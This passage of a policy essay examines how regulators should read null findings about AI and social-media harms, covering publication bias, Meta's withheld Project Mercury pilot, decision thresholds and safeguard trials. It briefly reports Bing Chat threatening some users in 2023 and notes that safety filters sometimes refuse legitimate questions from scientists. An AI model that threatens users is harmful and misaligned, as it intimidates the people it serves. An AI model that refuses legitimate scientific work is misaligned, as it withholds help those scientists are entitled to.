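Here *a* is the effect of a person's own feed, and *b* is the effect of living in a society where everyone else's feed is ranked. The share of users with ranked feeds is the same for both groups in the experiment, so *b* cancels out when researchers compare them, and the experiment measures only *a*. A law that ended ranking for everyone would change hostility by *a* + *b*.

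If *a* is 0.2 points and *b* is 4, the experiment will find an effect of about 0.2, but the law would have an effect of 4.2. Recruiting more people narrows the confidence interval around 0.2 without moving it towards 4.2. A very large sample may even do harm, because the narrow interval makes 0.2 look like a more authoritative answer to the question about society. The Danish labour study had the same limitation, so it could not detect an effect shared by chatbot users and non-users.

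An experiment can also be too short to measure the full effect. If ranking changes people slowly, through whom they follow and what they come to see as normal, a three-month experiment may capture only a small part of an effect that built up over ten years.

The effect on a whole society can also be smaller than the effect on individuals. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies as they adopted AI coding tools. The tools made coding more productive, but the companies' software output did not rise to match. When companies used AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for revision. A trial that timed only the writing of code would overstate the gain to the company. Similarly, if two rival political campaigns both used persuasive chatbots, the effects might cancel out. So *b* can be negative, and anyone who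 relies on *b* needs evidence about how it arises.

The direct way to measure *a* + *b* is to change the system for whole communities and compare them. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that companies often release products in stages anyway, because they cannot serve everyone at once. If a company chose the order of cities at random, researchers could compare cities that had the product with cities still waiting. Some of the shared effect would still cancel out, because people in different cities read the same national news. The interval would also be much wider with 40 cities than with 23,000 individuals. For a regulator considering a rule for everyone, this rough estimate may still be more useful than a precise one from individuals that leaves out the shared effect.

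### The objection that no finding is general enough

Every study involves particular people at a particular time, so a critic can dismiss any result by saying that it might not generalise. A company could use this argument against evidence of harm as easily as campaigners use it against a null finding. If regulators always accepted it, they would have no evidence to act on, since every policy applies past findings to a future case.

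A critic who doubts that a study applies to a new case has to name a specific difference between the two and say which way it pushes the result. Calling the METR sample small and non-generalisable, as Rogelberg did, does neither. Becker and colleagues did both when they proposed that knowing a project well makes AI less useful, which implies that the slowdown would shrink or reverse on unfamiliar code. They could also check this in their own data, where AI slowed developers more on the tasks they knew best. Bagchi and colleagues did both too, by naming the emergency measures and showing that they made Facebook's ranked feed look better than usual.

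Sometimes a critic can identify a relevant difference between two settings without knowing which way it changes the effect. For example, X and Facebook have different users and algorithms, and nobody knows whether that makes the effect on Facebook larger or smaller. This uncertainty should widen the range of plausible effects, but it is not a reason to assume that the unmeasured effect is harmful.

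Whether a difference between an experiment and a policy matters also depends on the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Guess and colleagues tested something similar, since in both cases individuals switch while everyone else's feed stays the same. Their null is good evidence that such an option will not quickly make its users less polarised, though people who choose it may differ from those assigned to it. The experiment did not test ending ranking for everyone, so the null is poor evidence about a law that would do that.

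## Which null findings are published and how officials read them

Bagchi and colleagues could challenge the Facebook feed experiment only because Guess and colleagues had published it. Academic researchers tend not to publish null findings, which makes effects look larger and more common than they are. Companies and other organisations with a stake in the answer have a reason to publish null findings about harm and withhold findings of harm, which would make harms look smaller. Officials therefore need to know who ran the studies before guessing what is missing from the public evidence.

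### Null findings that academics leave out

Publication bias is hard to measure because there is rarely a list of unpublished studies. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) avoided this problem by using the records of TESS, a US programme that funds survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. It traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012. TESS had reviewed every proposal and required adequate statistical power, so poor quality is unlikely to explain why some results were never published.

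Researchers published about 60% of the studies that supported most of their hypotheses, 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results. They never wrote up 65% of the null results, so most of the unpublished ones never reached an editor. Of 26 researchers who explained why, 15 thought a null result had no chance of publication and nine had turned to other projects. Two researchers whose experiments "didn't work out" later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

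Among the studies that researchers wrote up, null results were not published at a statistically significantly different rate from strong results. This is only weak evidence that editors treat the two alike, because the published percentages imply that researchers wrote up only about 17 null results. A rough 95% interval for the difference in publication rates runs from 20 percentage points in favor of null results to 30 points against them.

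A later experiment suggests that researchers expect null results to be harder to publish. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 economists descriptions of four hypothetical studies. In one, $8,000 in aid to poor students raised the share completing a degree by either 6.6 or 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9 points in both versions. On average, the economists thought a null result made a study 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published (95% interval 11.9 to 16.2), a fall of about a quarter. They also rated its quality 0.37 standard deviations lower. Editors and PhD students reacted similarly. Only 3.4% of the invited economists took part, and they were guessing what journals would do, but such guesses lead researchers to abandon null results.

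Part of this penalty may be reasonable. The interval for the null version of the student aid study runs from about −4.6 to +6.8 points, so it would tell someone deciding whether to fund the programme little. But usefulness can't explain the ratings in a second experiment, where PhD students and early-career researchers rated null results as 1.27 standard deviations less precise than significant ones with the same standard error. They were judging precision by significance. Someone who takes every null as proof of no effect does the same, but overestimates the precision of null results.

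Some null findings reach the best journals, including the 279 null claims in Fitzgerald's audit. One came from a trial in Chennai, India, in which about 400 people slept 27 minutes longer each night. The abstract reported "no detectable effects" on productivity or well-being, contrary to expert predictions.

### Studies that companies keep to themselves

Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, nine were published, four were under review and three were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. The true share of unpublished studies is probably higher, because only one person from an AI company agreed to an interview despite repeated requests.

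Withholding a study for security reasons can bias the evidence, even when done in good faith. A trial in which a chatbot greatly helped novices make something dangerous would be riskier to publish than one in which it made no difference. If developers and governments withhold the riskier results, too large a share of published biological trials will be null.

The best-documented dispute about a withheld result concerns Meta. Most of the details come from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by lawyers for US school districts suing Meta and other platforms. It presents one side's argument and relies on quotations those lawyers chose. According to the brief, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in late 2019 to design an experiment, called Project Mercury, that would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram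 for a month. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

The plaintiffs allege that Meta then halted the project, blamed the result on media coverage of the company and never disclosed it. They quote Nick Clegg asking whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. They also quote an employee who worried that, if the results leaked, Meta would look like a tobacco company hiding what it knew about cigarettes.

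Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a different explanation, quoted in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025). He said the pilot tested whether the design could overcome expectation effects, and that Meta stopped because the design could not. He said the pilot showed only that quitting Facebook improved the mood of people who already thought it was harming them. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Stone also accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes", and that the underlying documents were not public at the time.

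Both sides therefore accept that Meta ran a pilot, that people who left Facebook reported feeling better and that the study went no further. They disagree about why it ended and what the result meant. A related case brought by US states did not resolve these disagreements. In 2026 the judge let that case go to trial, but the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* made no finding about the specific statements the states called deceptive. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta then agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, but a settlement does not establish that the allegations were true.

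Stone's objection is partly valid, because people know when they have quit Facebook and their beliefs about it may affect their answers. But every experiment that asks people to leave a platform has this problem, and academics publish theirs with a warning. A company that withholds a flawed study showing harm should apply the same standard to its studies that find no harm.

The plaintiffs' account has gaps too. Their brief gives no sample size or confidence interval for the pilot, so readers can't tell from it how strong the evidence was. The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to Congress in December 2020. Senators had asked whether Facebook could determine if heavier use among teenage girls was correlated with depression or anxiety, and the company answered "No". The pilot alone doesn't show that this answer was false, because the brief describes the participants only as "people". The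 plaintiffs also cite surveys of teenagers, which bear more directly on the senators' question.

A similar dispute concerns OpenAI. In December 2025, Wired reported in *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* that the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. Wired cited people close to the matter and reported that a departing economist had complained to colleagues that the economic research team was becoming an advocacy arm. OpenAI said the team rigorously analyzes disruption as well as benefits. The dispute involves no known result, and outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing which studies the team started.

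A null finding is much weaker evidence when regulators don't know how many studies the company has run. A null from a study with 80% power can raise a regulator's confidence that there is no effect from 50% to 83%, but only if the company would have published any result. Suppose the company runs five such experiments on a harm and publishes one null if it has any. Even if the harm is real, the company will have at least one null to publish 67% of the time. The published null should then raise the regulator's confidence only to about 60%, although the paper may look the same in both cases.

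### One effect studied twenty times

Suppose an AI tool raises some harmful behaviour by 0.2 standard deviations, and 20 teams each test it with 50 people per group. Each study has a standard error of √(2/50) = 0.2, and therefore 17% power. On average, three or four of the studies will be significant and the other sixteen or seventeen will be null.

In a typical case, three studies are significant and 17 are null. An estimate has to reach 0.39 to be significant, so each significant study reports at least about twice the true effect. The table uses the average values that such studies would produce.

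| What the reader sees | Average estimate | 95% interval, ignoring selection | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the three significant studies | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.73 | The tool does serious harm |
| Only the 17 nulls, read one by one | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.24 | Study after study finds nothing |
| A count of votes | None | None | No effect, by 17 to 3 |
| All 20 studies pooled | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.29 | The tool does a small but real harm |

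Only the pooled estimate, which has a standard error of about 0.045, is right. The three significant studies give an interval that excludes the true effect. The average of the null findings is clearly above zero even though none of them is significant alone, so calling them null understates the information they contain.

Adding studies does not make vote counting more accurate, since 200 such studies would split about 166 to 34 against an effect. A careful reader could still learn something from the count, because if the tool did nothing, three or more of the 20 studies would show a significant harm only about 1% of the time.

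At the publication rates Franco and colleagues found, about two of the significant studies and three of the nulls would be published. The average effect in those studies would be about 0.28, which is 40% too high. If a company had run all 20 studies and released only the nulls, the average would be 30% too low, and a reader who saw only the conclusions would think the effect was zero.

Pooling therefore works only if the analyst can find all the studies and they are similar enough for their average to be meaningful. Statistical corrections for publication bias can help, but they usually assume that the missing studies found little or no effect, so they tend to shrink the estimated effect. If a company has withheld evidence of harm, such a correction moves the estimate further from the truth.

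### How officials read the evidence

Officials who ignore how precise studies are can misread the evidence even when every study is published. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how policymakers, practitioners and researchers respond to evaluations of development programmes, recruiting some of them at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to the width of the confidence interval, a bias that Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect.

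Someone with this bias would react in much the same way to the scam-message experiment with 100 people per group and the one with 4,800, although only the larger one answered the regulator's question. Officials' preference for good news might also make them too slow to give up on a label after a null finding about its benefits, and too quick to believe that a chatbot is safe after a null finding about its harms. The claim about harms is a guess, because Vivalt and Coville studied programmes that were meant to help people.

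Evidence from Brazil is more encouraging. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that mayors would pay to learn the results of evaluations, changed their beliefs in response and valued larger studies more. This may be because sample size is easier to understand than a confidence interval. But sample size is only a rough guide to precision. A study with many students can still give an imprecise estimate if researchers assign whole classrooms to treatment instead of individual students, or if the outcome is rare.

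Officials also respond weakly to the size of an effect. Toma and Bell (2024), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US government policymakers to value programmes with different impacts. The elasticity was about 0.33, so doubling a programme's impact raised its perceived value by only about a quarter. Showing two programmes side by side, or converting the total cost into an annual cost per person affected, raised the elasticity by about 0.2.

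Aids similar to Toma and Bell's might help officials read null findings, though Toma and Bell did not test whether officials notice precision. A briefing could put a small trial next to a large one and convert both ends of each interval into numbers of people. The result of the small scam experiment could be reported as "p = 0.78" or as "between 120,000 fewer and 160,000 more victims per million readers", and the second is much harder to mistake for "no effect".

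The economists in the experiment by Chopra and colleagues rated null results 0.34 standard deviations lower in quality when the description gave a p-value instead of a standard error. The p-value also seemed to increase the publication penalty by 3.7 points, but the interval for that difference includes zero (p = 0.09). Chopra (2023), in a summary also called *The Null Result Penalty*, says the 3.7-point difference demonstrates that how researchers communicate uncertainty matters, but the quality ratings support that claim better.

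### Registration, forecasts and compulsory disclosure

Registering a study publicly before it starts lets others know that it exists. The registry entry for *Evaluating Social Media* (2018), an academic experiment, lists 3,051 planned participants and a dated analysis plan. If the researchers had never reported a result, others could have asked why. But the entry leaves the minimum detectable effect blank. The analysis plan may give the figure, but an official trying to interpret a null shouldn't have to search for it. Outsiders may also never learn of company experiments that nobody registers.

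With a registered report, a journal reviews the study's design and commits to publishing it before the results exist. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Part of the gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas. The main reason researchers gave Franco and colleagues for abandoning null findings was that they didn't expect to be able to publish them, and registered reports remove that reason. However, review takes time, and a developer may replace the AI model before the experiment begins.

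Forecasts collected before the results help readers judge how surprising a null is, as they did for the laboratory biology trial, but they probably won't get more nulls published. In the study by Chopra and colleagues, telling economists that experts had predicted a null did not reduce the penalty for null results, and telling them that experts had predicted a large effect increased it by 6.3 points.

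The US government has endorsed publishing null findings in principle. Under President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, federal agencies should expect science to be "accepting of negative results as positive outcomes" and to communicate error and uncertainty, among other things. Agencies need to apply these two standards together, because accepting a negative result without reporting its uncertainty would give an inconclusive null the same standing as an informative one.

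The order also gives senior officials chosen by agency heads a role in handling violations. Many scientists objected that political appointees could use this power to reject research they disliked. An appointee could, for example, dismiss evidence of harm as too uncertain while accepting an equally uncertain null finding. The order governs how federal agencies conduct and use science, so it would not have required Meta to publish Project Mercury.

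Only compulsory disclosure would make that kind of study public. Paskov and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. Those laws target catastrophic risks, so they don't cover most research on users' mental health or jobs. A duty to report also needs enforcement, as medicine shows. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that only 41% of the trials covered by a US law had reported results on time, and 64% had reported them at all.

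The strongest argument against compulsory disclosure is that companies that must publish their findings might decide it is safest not to do the research. A Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research because people would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The school districts' brief quotes an employee who didn't want a catchy acronym for a study of teenagers because it would make the study sound more interesting if it leaked.

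Regulators could reduce that incentive by requiring certain studies, or by having outside researchers run them under an agreement that prevents the company from blocking publication. Meta accepted such terms for the 2020 election experiments. For studies with dangerous details, a developer could give the full report to a government agency and publish only the number of participants, the main outcome and the confidence interval. A public list of every such study, including those still under way, would let readers see whether a published null result was the only attempt or one of several.

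## How much a null finding should change a decision

Even if every study were on a public list, an official who reads a null finding would still have to decide whether to act. That decision depends on how likely the harm is, how much damage it would do and how much it would cost to prevent.

### A threshold for acting

Suppose an agency can prevent a possible harm completely with a measure that costs $10 million. If the harm is real and the agency does nothing, it will cost $500 million. The measure is worth adopting if the expected loss from doing nothing is larger than the price of the measure, which means:

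adopt if probability of harm > cost of measure / cost of harm

Here the threshold is 10/500, or 2%. Doctors face the same problem when they choose between monitoring a patient and treating early. Drawing on Pauker and Kassirer (1975), Manski (2026) derives this rule in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* for a treatment that always prevents the disease. The doctor should treat if the probability of illness exceeds the burden of treating a healthy patient divided by the loss from the illness.

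Suppose the agency thinks there is a 10% chance that the harm is real, and then a study finds no significant effect. The agency can update that 10% using the likelihood ratio for a null finding.

| Power of the study | Probability of harm after a null | Expected loss from doing nothing | Adopt the $10 million measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study yet | 10% | $50 million | Yes |
| 35% | 7.1% | $35 million | Yes |
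| 80% | 2.3% | $11 million | Yes, narrowly |
| 95% | 0.6% | $3 million | No |

A null finding from a study with the usual 80% power cuts the probability of harm by more than three quarters, but the agency should still adopt the measure. A null finding could change its decision only if the study had at least 83% power.

If the harm would cost only $50 million, the threshold is 20%. The agency should reject the measure before anyone runs a study, because the 10% probability of harm is already below that threshold. A lobbyist who cites a null finding against the measure would be right to oppose it, but the null finding would not have changed the decision. A significant finding of harm would have changed it, since at 80% power it would have raised the probability from 10% to 64%.

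### Partial remedies, graded harms and disputed priors

Few measures prevent a harm completely. If this one prevented only a quarter of the $500 million harm, the threshold would quadruple to 8%. The agency would adopt the measure at 10% but not at 7.1%, so even a null finding from a study with 35% power would justify dropping it.

Harms also vary in size. Suppose the 10% consists of an 8% chance of a modest harm costing $100 million and a 2% chance of a severe one costing $2.1 billion. The average cost of a real harm is still $500 million. A study has 20% power to detect the modest harm and 95% power to detect the severe one, which averages 35%. After a null finding, the chance of some harm is still 7.1%, but nearly all of that is the modest kind. The expected loss falls to $9.2 million, so the measure is no longer worth its cost, although it would still pass the simple rule. If the study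 can detect only the modest harm, which is likely when the severe one is rare, the simple rule instead understates the expected loss. A better rule compares the cost of the measure with the expected loss averaged over all the effects that are still plausible given the data.

The hardest problem is that people disagree about the starting probability. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance of the $500 million harm, the agency thinks 10% and a campaign group thinks 30%. After a null finding from a study with 95% power, their estimates should be about 0.05%, 0.6% and 2.2%. The company opposed the measure from the start, and the campaign group should still support it. Only the agency should change its position on the measure, even though all three accept the study and agree on the costs.

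### Manski's case for decision theory

The economist Charles Manski thinks medicine should stop using significance tests to choose treatments. By convention, researchers recommend a new treatment only if it does significantly better than standard care. Manski objects that they accept a 5% chance of adopting a useless treatment but a 10% to 20% chance of missing a useful one, and that nothing in the theory of testing justifies the difference. He also objects that the tests don't account for how much patients lose from each mistake, and that standard theory covers only two options at a time.

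All these objections apply to regulation. If a regulator requires significant evidence of harm before making a rule, it makes no rule by default and treats missing a catastrophic harm as no worse than missing a minor one. Regulators also usually have more than two options, including monitoring a product, labelling it or restricting who can use it.

Manski would judge a decision procedure by its regret, which is the chance of making the wrong choice multiplied by the loss from making it. One trial enrolled 1,939 melanoma patients to compare lymph node surgery with observation. The researchers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which is a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Manski and Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret that low, assuming that a common side effect of surgery reduces a patient's welfare by a fifth. An AI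 experiment that is too small for a significance test may still be large enough to guide a choice between two options, if a mistake in either direction would be about equally harmful.

The agency can also decide without agreeing on a prior by using the minimax-regret criterion, which picks the option whose worst-case regret is smallest. If the agency always adopts the $10 million measure, it wastes at most $10 million. If it drops the measure after a null and the $500 million harm is real, it loses an extra $490 million each time the study misses the harm. A study with 95% power misses the harm 5% of the time, for an average loss of $24.5 million. That is more than $10 million, so the agency should keep the measure. The study would need about 98% power for a null to justify dropping it.

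Minimax regret has a serious weakness, because it ignores how likely each possible harm is. With the $50 million harm and no study, an agency using it would adopt the measure, although a 10% chance of harm does not justify the cost. Manski accepts decisions based on priors when the priors have a credible foundation. When they don't, an agency can repeat the calculation with several priors and publish which ones would support the measure.

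In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that governments can choose policies without first deciding which hypothesis is true. A climate planner, for example, can compare moderate and aggressive emission cuts across a range of possible damage. Likewise, an AI regulator can choose a safeguard without first declaring a chatbot safe or dangerous. Manski also lists ways that analysts overstate certainty. One of them, "wishful extrapolation", fairly describes NTIA's generalization from RAND's two chatbots to every model available in 2024.

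### Should regulators wait for evidence of harm?

In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that the US should write new rules for AI only once it understands the marginal risk, the risk AI poses beyond that of existing computer systems. Casado is a partner at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The argument has three premises, and each affects a different part of the decision rule.

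Casado's first premise is that existing policies apply to AI systems. a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* adds that criminal, civil rights and consumer protection laws should still apply when someone uses AI to break them. If these laws work, a new rule prevents less harm, which raises the threshold.

Another premise is that earlier fears proved wrong. Casado cites GPT-2, a 2019 language model that many called too dangerous to release, and predictions that deepfakes would distort the 2024 US election. These cases are a reason for a lower prior, but "we haven't seen a single meaningful example" is itself a null finding, and it counts for little unless somebody had looked in a way that would probably have found one. Casado was also writing about the models of 2024.

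Finally, Casado argues that bad rules can slow innovation, protect large companies from competitors and even weaken security, as with attempts to add backdoors to encryption. These possible harms count against the measure. The concern is still influential in Washington. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) urges Congress to pass light-touch rules and notes that heavier ones would have to survive a presidential veto.

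These premises could justify waiting, but a legislature is not always right to act only on a significant finding of harm. With a 10% prior and a study with 80% power, a significant finding raises the probability of harm to 64% and a null lowers it to 2.3%. Acting only on a significant finding is therefore the right policy after the study if the threshold for acting lies between those figures, which means the harm would cost between 1.6 and 44 times as much as the measure. With 35% power, the range narrows to between 2.3 and 14 times. This policy works for moderate harms and good studies but fails for catastrophic harms, especially when the studies are small. Before any study, waiting is right only if the harm would cost less than ten times as much as the measure.

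Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards inaction, because some harms are hard to measure and companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Casper and colleagues also warn against relying on a clean record, citing the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on its tenth launch. Nine successful launches are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 28% per launch.

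Casper and colleagues' main proposal is to separate rules that limit what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as registering a model or reporting incidents. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone the limits, but they think it is a reason to adopt registration and reporting sooner, since those rules produce the missing evidence. Reporting rules also usually cost less, which lowers the threshold for adopting them.

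The weak point of registering a model is that it does not in itself prevent any harm. Its value depends on whether the information could lead someone to make a different decision later. Casper and colleagues also call the risk of extra paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks to society. That is plausible for registration, but harder to accept for all 15 of their proposed requirements. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to meet the most burdensome of these, but that does not reassure a smaller developer that has made no such promise.

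A 2024 article by Bommasani and others called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, and Casper and colleagues criticised it as too vague. The two sides have since moved closer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends public disclosure, outside assessments, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents, all of which resemble items on the list by Casper and colleagues. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a state safety bill. Esmer and Ozel (2026) called for a standardised and independently verified system for tracking AI's harms in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*.

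Bommasani and colleagues also reject the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They would let regulators use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past industries, which can all better support a prior. But they agree with Casado that policymakers should focus on marginal risk.

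### The cost of needless rules

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The 2025 edition had warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition adds the risk of entrenchment, which matters because a needless rule does much more harm if nobody can remove it.

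A low threshold for action will produce many needless rules even if the agency calculates everything correctly. Suppose it faces 50 separate risks, each with a 3% chance of being real. Each would cause $500 million of harm if real, and a $10 million measure would prevent it. The agency should adopt all 50 measures, because they cost $500 million in total and will prevent $750 million of harm on average. But 48 or 49 of them will typically prevent nothing, so critics will be able to list dozens of rules that really were unnecessary.

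The calculation also depends on the full cost of a rule, including delayed products and research that never happens. If the true cost were $20 million each, the agency would be spending $1 billion to prevent $750 million of harm. Regulators who demand that their critics estimate harm precisely should estimate compliance costs just as precisely.

### Acting now or waiting for a better study

An inconclusive null finding often leads to a call for a better study. Until the results arrive, the agency should base its decision on which mistakes it can reverse.

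Suppose the $10 million and $500 million are yearly costs, and a new study will take a year. Without the measure, the expected loss during that year is $50 million, so the agency should adopt the measure while the study runs. If the study has 95% power and finds nothing, the agency can drop the measure. Averaged over both possible results, such a study is worth about $6 million for each year the measure would otherwise have stayed in force. A study with 80% power is worth nothing for this decision, because the agency would keep the measure whatever the result.

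This plan works only if the agency can drop the measure later. A rule that expires unless the legislature renews it makes that possible. If the rule is likely to become permanent, the agency should count its cost over many years and may be right to wait, provided the harm in the meantime is tolerable and reversible.

Some harms cannot be reversed. A developer that withholds a model's weights this year can release them next year, but it cannot take back weights it has already released. Draft US guidance from 2023, quoted in the CGO's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, said that delaying a regulation may be especially costly when it protects against irreversible harm. Whether to wait also depends on the speed of learning. In climate policy, according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best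 when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action.

A regulator can also limit how fast a technology spreads instead of banning it or doing nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology that nobody can scale back once it has spread. People learn about its dangers partly by using it more widely and partly as time passes. The firm may know more than the regulator and may not bear all of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the policy that performs best in the worst case in this model is a cap on how fast the technology can expand, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A null finding from limited use would then justify raising the cap rather than removing it, though the regulator would still need a prior to set the cap.

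In an essay for METR, Righetti (2026), who helped run Active Site's laboratory trial of novices, suggests running thorough trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick automated tests that developers run on every model. Thorough trials take too long to repeat for every release. Developers have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial.

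Under this proposal, a dangerous model could be on sale for months before the next trial. Righetti considers this tolerable only if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten safeguards afterwards, which is possible when the model runs on the developer's own servers. The proposal does not cover models that anyone can download, or cases where the gap between trials is too long or the stakes are too high.

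The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti thinks the main obstacle to running more trials is finding skilled staff, not money. A trial large enough for a null finding to change a decision would cost more, since the laboratory trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. Even if a trial with 95% power cost ten times as much, it would pay for itself in about three years in the example above.

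Righetti also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts only after a worrying result must either delay releasing its model or release it unprotected. Once switched on, a filter will also sometimes refuse legitimate questions from scientists. So a developer can justify building a filter at a lower probability of harm than applying it strictly to every user. Righetti adds that deploying filters early helps engineers reduce wrong refusals.

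Some developers have already acted on inconclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These companies required evidence of safety before they would release a model without the extra safeguards. If they had instead waited for significant evidence of harm, the same test results would have given them no reason to add the safeguards.

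Later null findings can still justify relaxing such safeguards. Righetti sees the laboratory result as evidence that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from automated tests, but warns that the trial may have understated what the models could do because some participants were slow learners. For example, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them work out why an experiment had failed.

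### When the null concerns a remedy or a benefit

If a harm is already well established, the uncertainty is about how much of it a remedy prevents. The break-even point is again the cost of the measure divided by the cost of the harm, but it is now the share of the harm that the measure must prevent rather than a probability. A label that costs $10 million a year and addresses a $500 million harm needs to prevent only 2% of it to break even.

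The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues ruled out the possibility that an AI label removes more than about a fifth of a message's persuasive effect. That result is not precise enough to reject a cheap label that has to remove only 2% to justify its cost, but it would be a strong argument against a $150 million labelling scheme that would have to remove 30%. If legislators do drop a label, they still have to consider other ways to address the harm.

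How much a null finding should change a decision also depends on the default option. Manski describes an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir for severe COVID-19, in which 19 of 99 treated patients died, compared with 25 of 100 given only standard care. The difference was 5.8 percentage points in the drugs' favour, with a 95% interval from 17.3 points fewer deaths to 5.7 points more. The researchers concluded that they had observed "no benefit", and US treatment guidelines described the findings as negative. Manski objects that favouring standard care made little sense for a new disease that had no good standard treatment. The much larger RECOVERY trial later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths, but the first trial was far too small to support that conclusion.

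Nulls about benefits usually involve smaller and more evenly balanced stakes. Suppose an AI tutor costs a school $30 per pupil and a learning gain would be worth $60. The school should buy the tutor if the probability of a gain is above 50%. If the school starts at 55%, a null from a study with only 35% power lowers the probability to 46%, so it should not buy the tutor. In the $500 million example, even a null with 80% power did not change the decision. The school can also easily reverse its choice by buying the tutor next year if a better study finds a gain.

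A null finding about benefits can strengthen the case for a safety rule. Much of the case against restricting an AI tool is that its users would lose its benefits. If good studies show that those benefits are small, users lose less, and a lower probability of harm is enough to justify the restriction.

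## Standards for using null findings in regulation

Agencies rarely have time to work out probabilities and expected losses from scratch when they receive a null finding. Agreed rules for interpreting such findings would help, and AI regulators could borrow some that medicine and the US government already use.

### Rules that already exist

Panels that write medical guidelines use GRADE to rate their certainty about a treatment's effect. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how to rate imprecise results. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" certainty and can fall to "moderate", "low" or "very low". The panel chooses a minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. If the estimated effect is smaller than that, the panel rates its certainty that the treatment makes little or no difference. It lowers the rating by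 one level if the 95% confidence interval extends past the minimal important difference, and usually by two if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

GRADE has set wording for each certainty rating. At high certainty a treatment "has little to no benefit", at moderate certainty it "likely has" little to none, and at low certainty it "may have" little to none. This wording is clearer than "no significant effect", but it can still mislead. In the invented scam experiments, the regulator cared about a change of 3 percentage points. The experiment with 4,800 people per group would keep its high rating. The one with 100 per group would drop two levels, so officials would write that AI-written messages "may" make little or no difference, even though the data were consistent with 16 more victims per 100 people. An agency that uses GRADE's wording should print the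 confidence interval beside it.

GRADE also bases importance on the absolute effect on a patient, which suits medicine better than misuse. Suppose one in a thousand people who attempt a dangerous laboratory task would succeed without AI. The upper limit from the laboratory trial of novices, a 2.62-fold rise, would mean 1.6 more successes per thousand people. Many patients would accept a mild side effect that rare, but a single successful attack could kill thousands of people. Guyatt and colleagues say that the minimal important difference should reflect the values of patients or the public. For misuse, it should reflect the values of the possible victims rather than those of the people using the chatbot.

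Medicine regulators also expect companies to set the margin of a non-inferiority trial in advance. A margin set in advance can still be far too wide, so an agency needs a say in how wide the margin is as well as when researchers set it.

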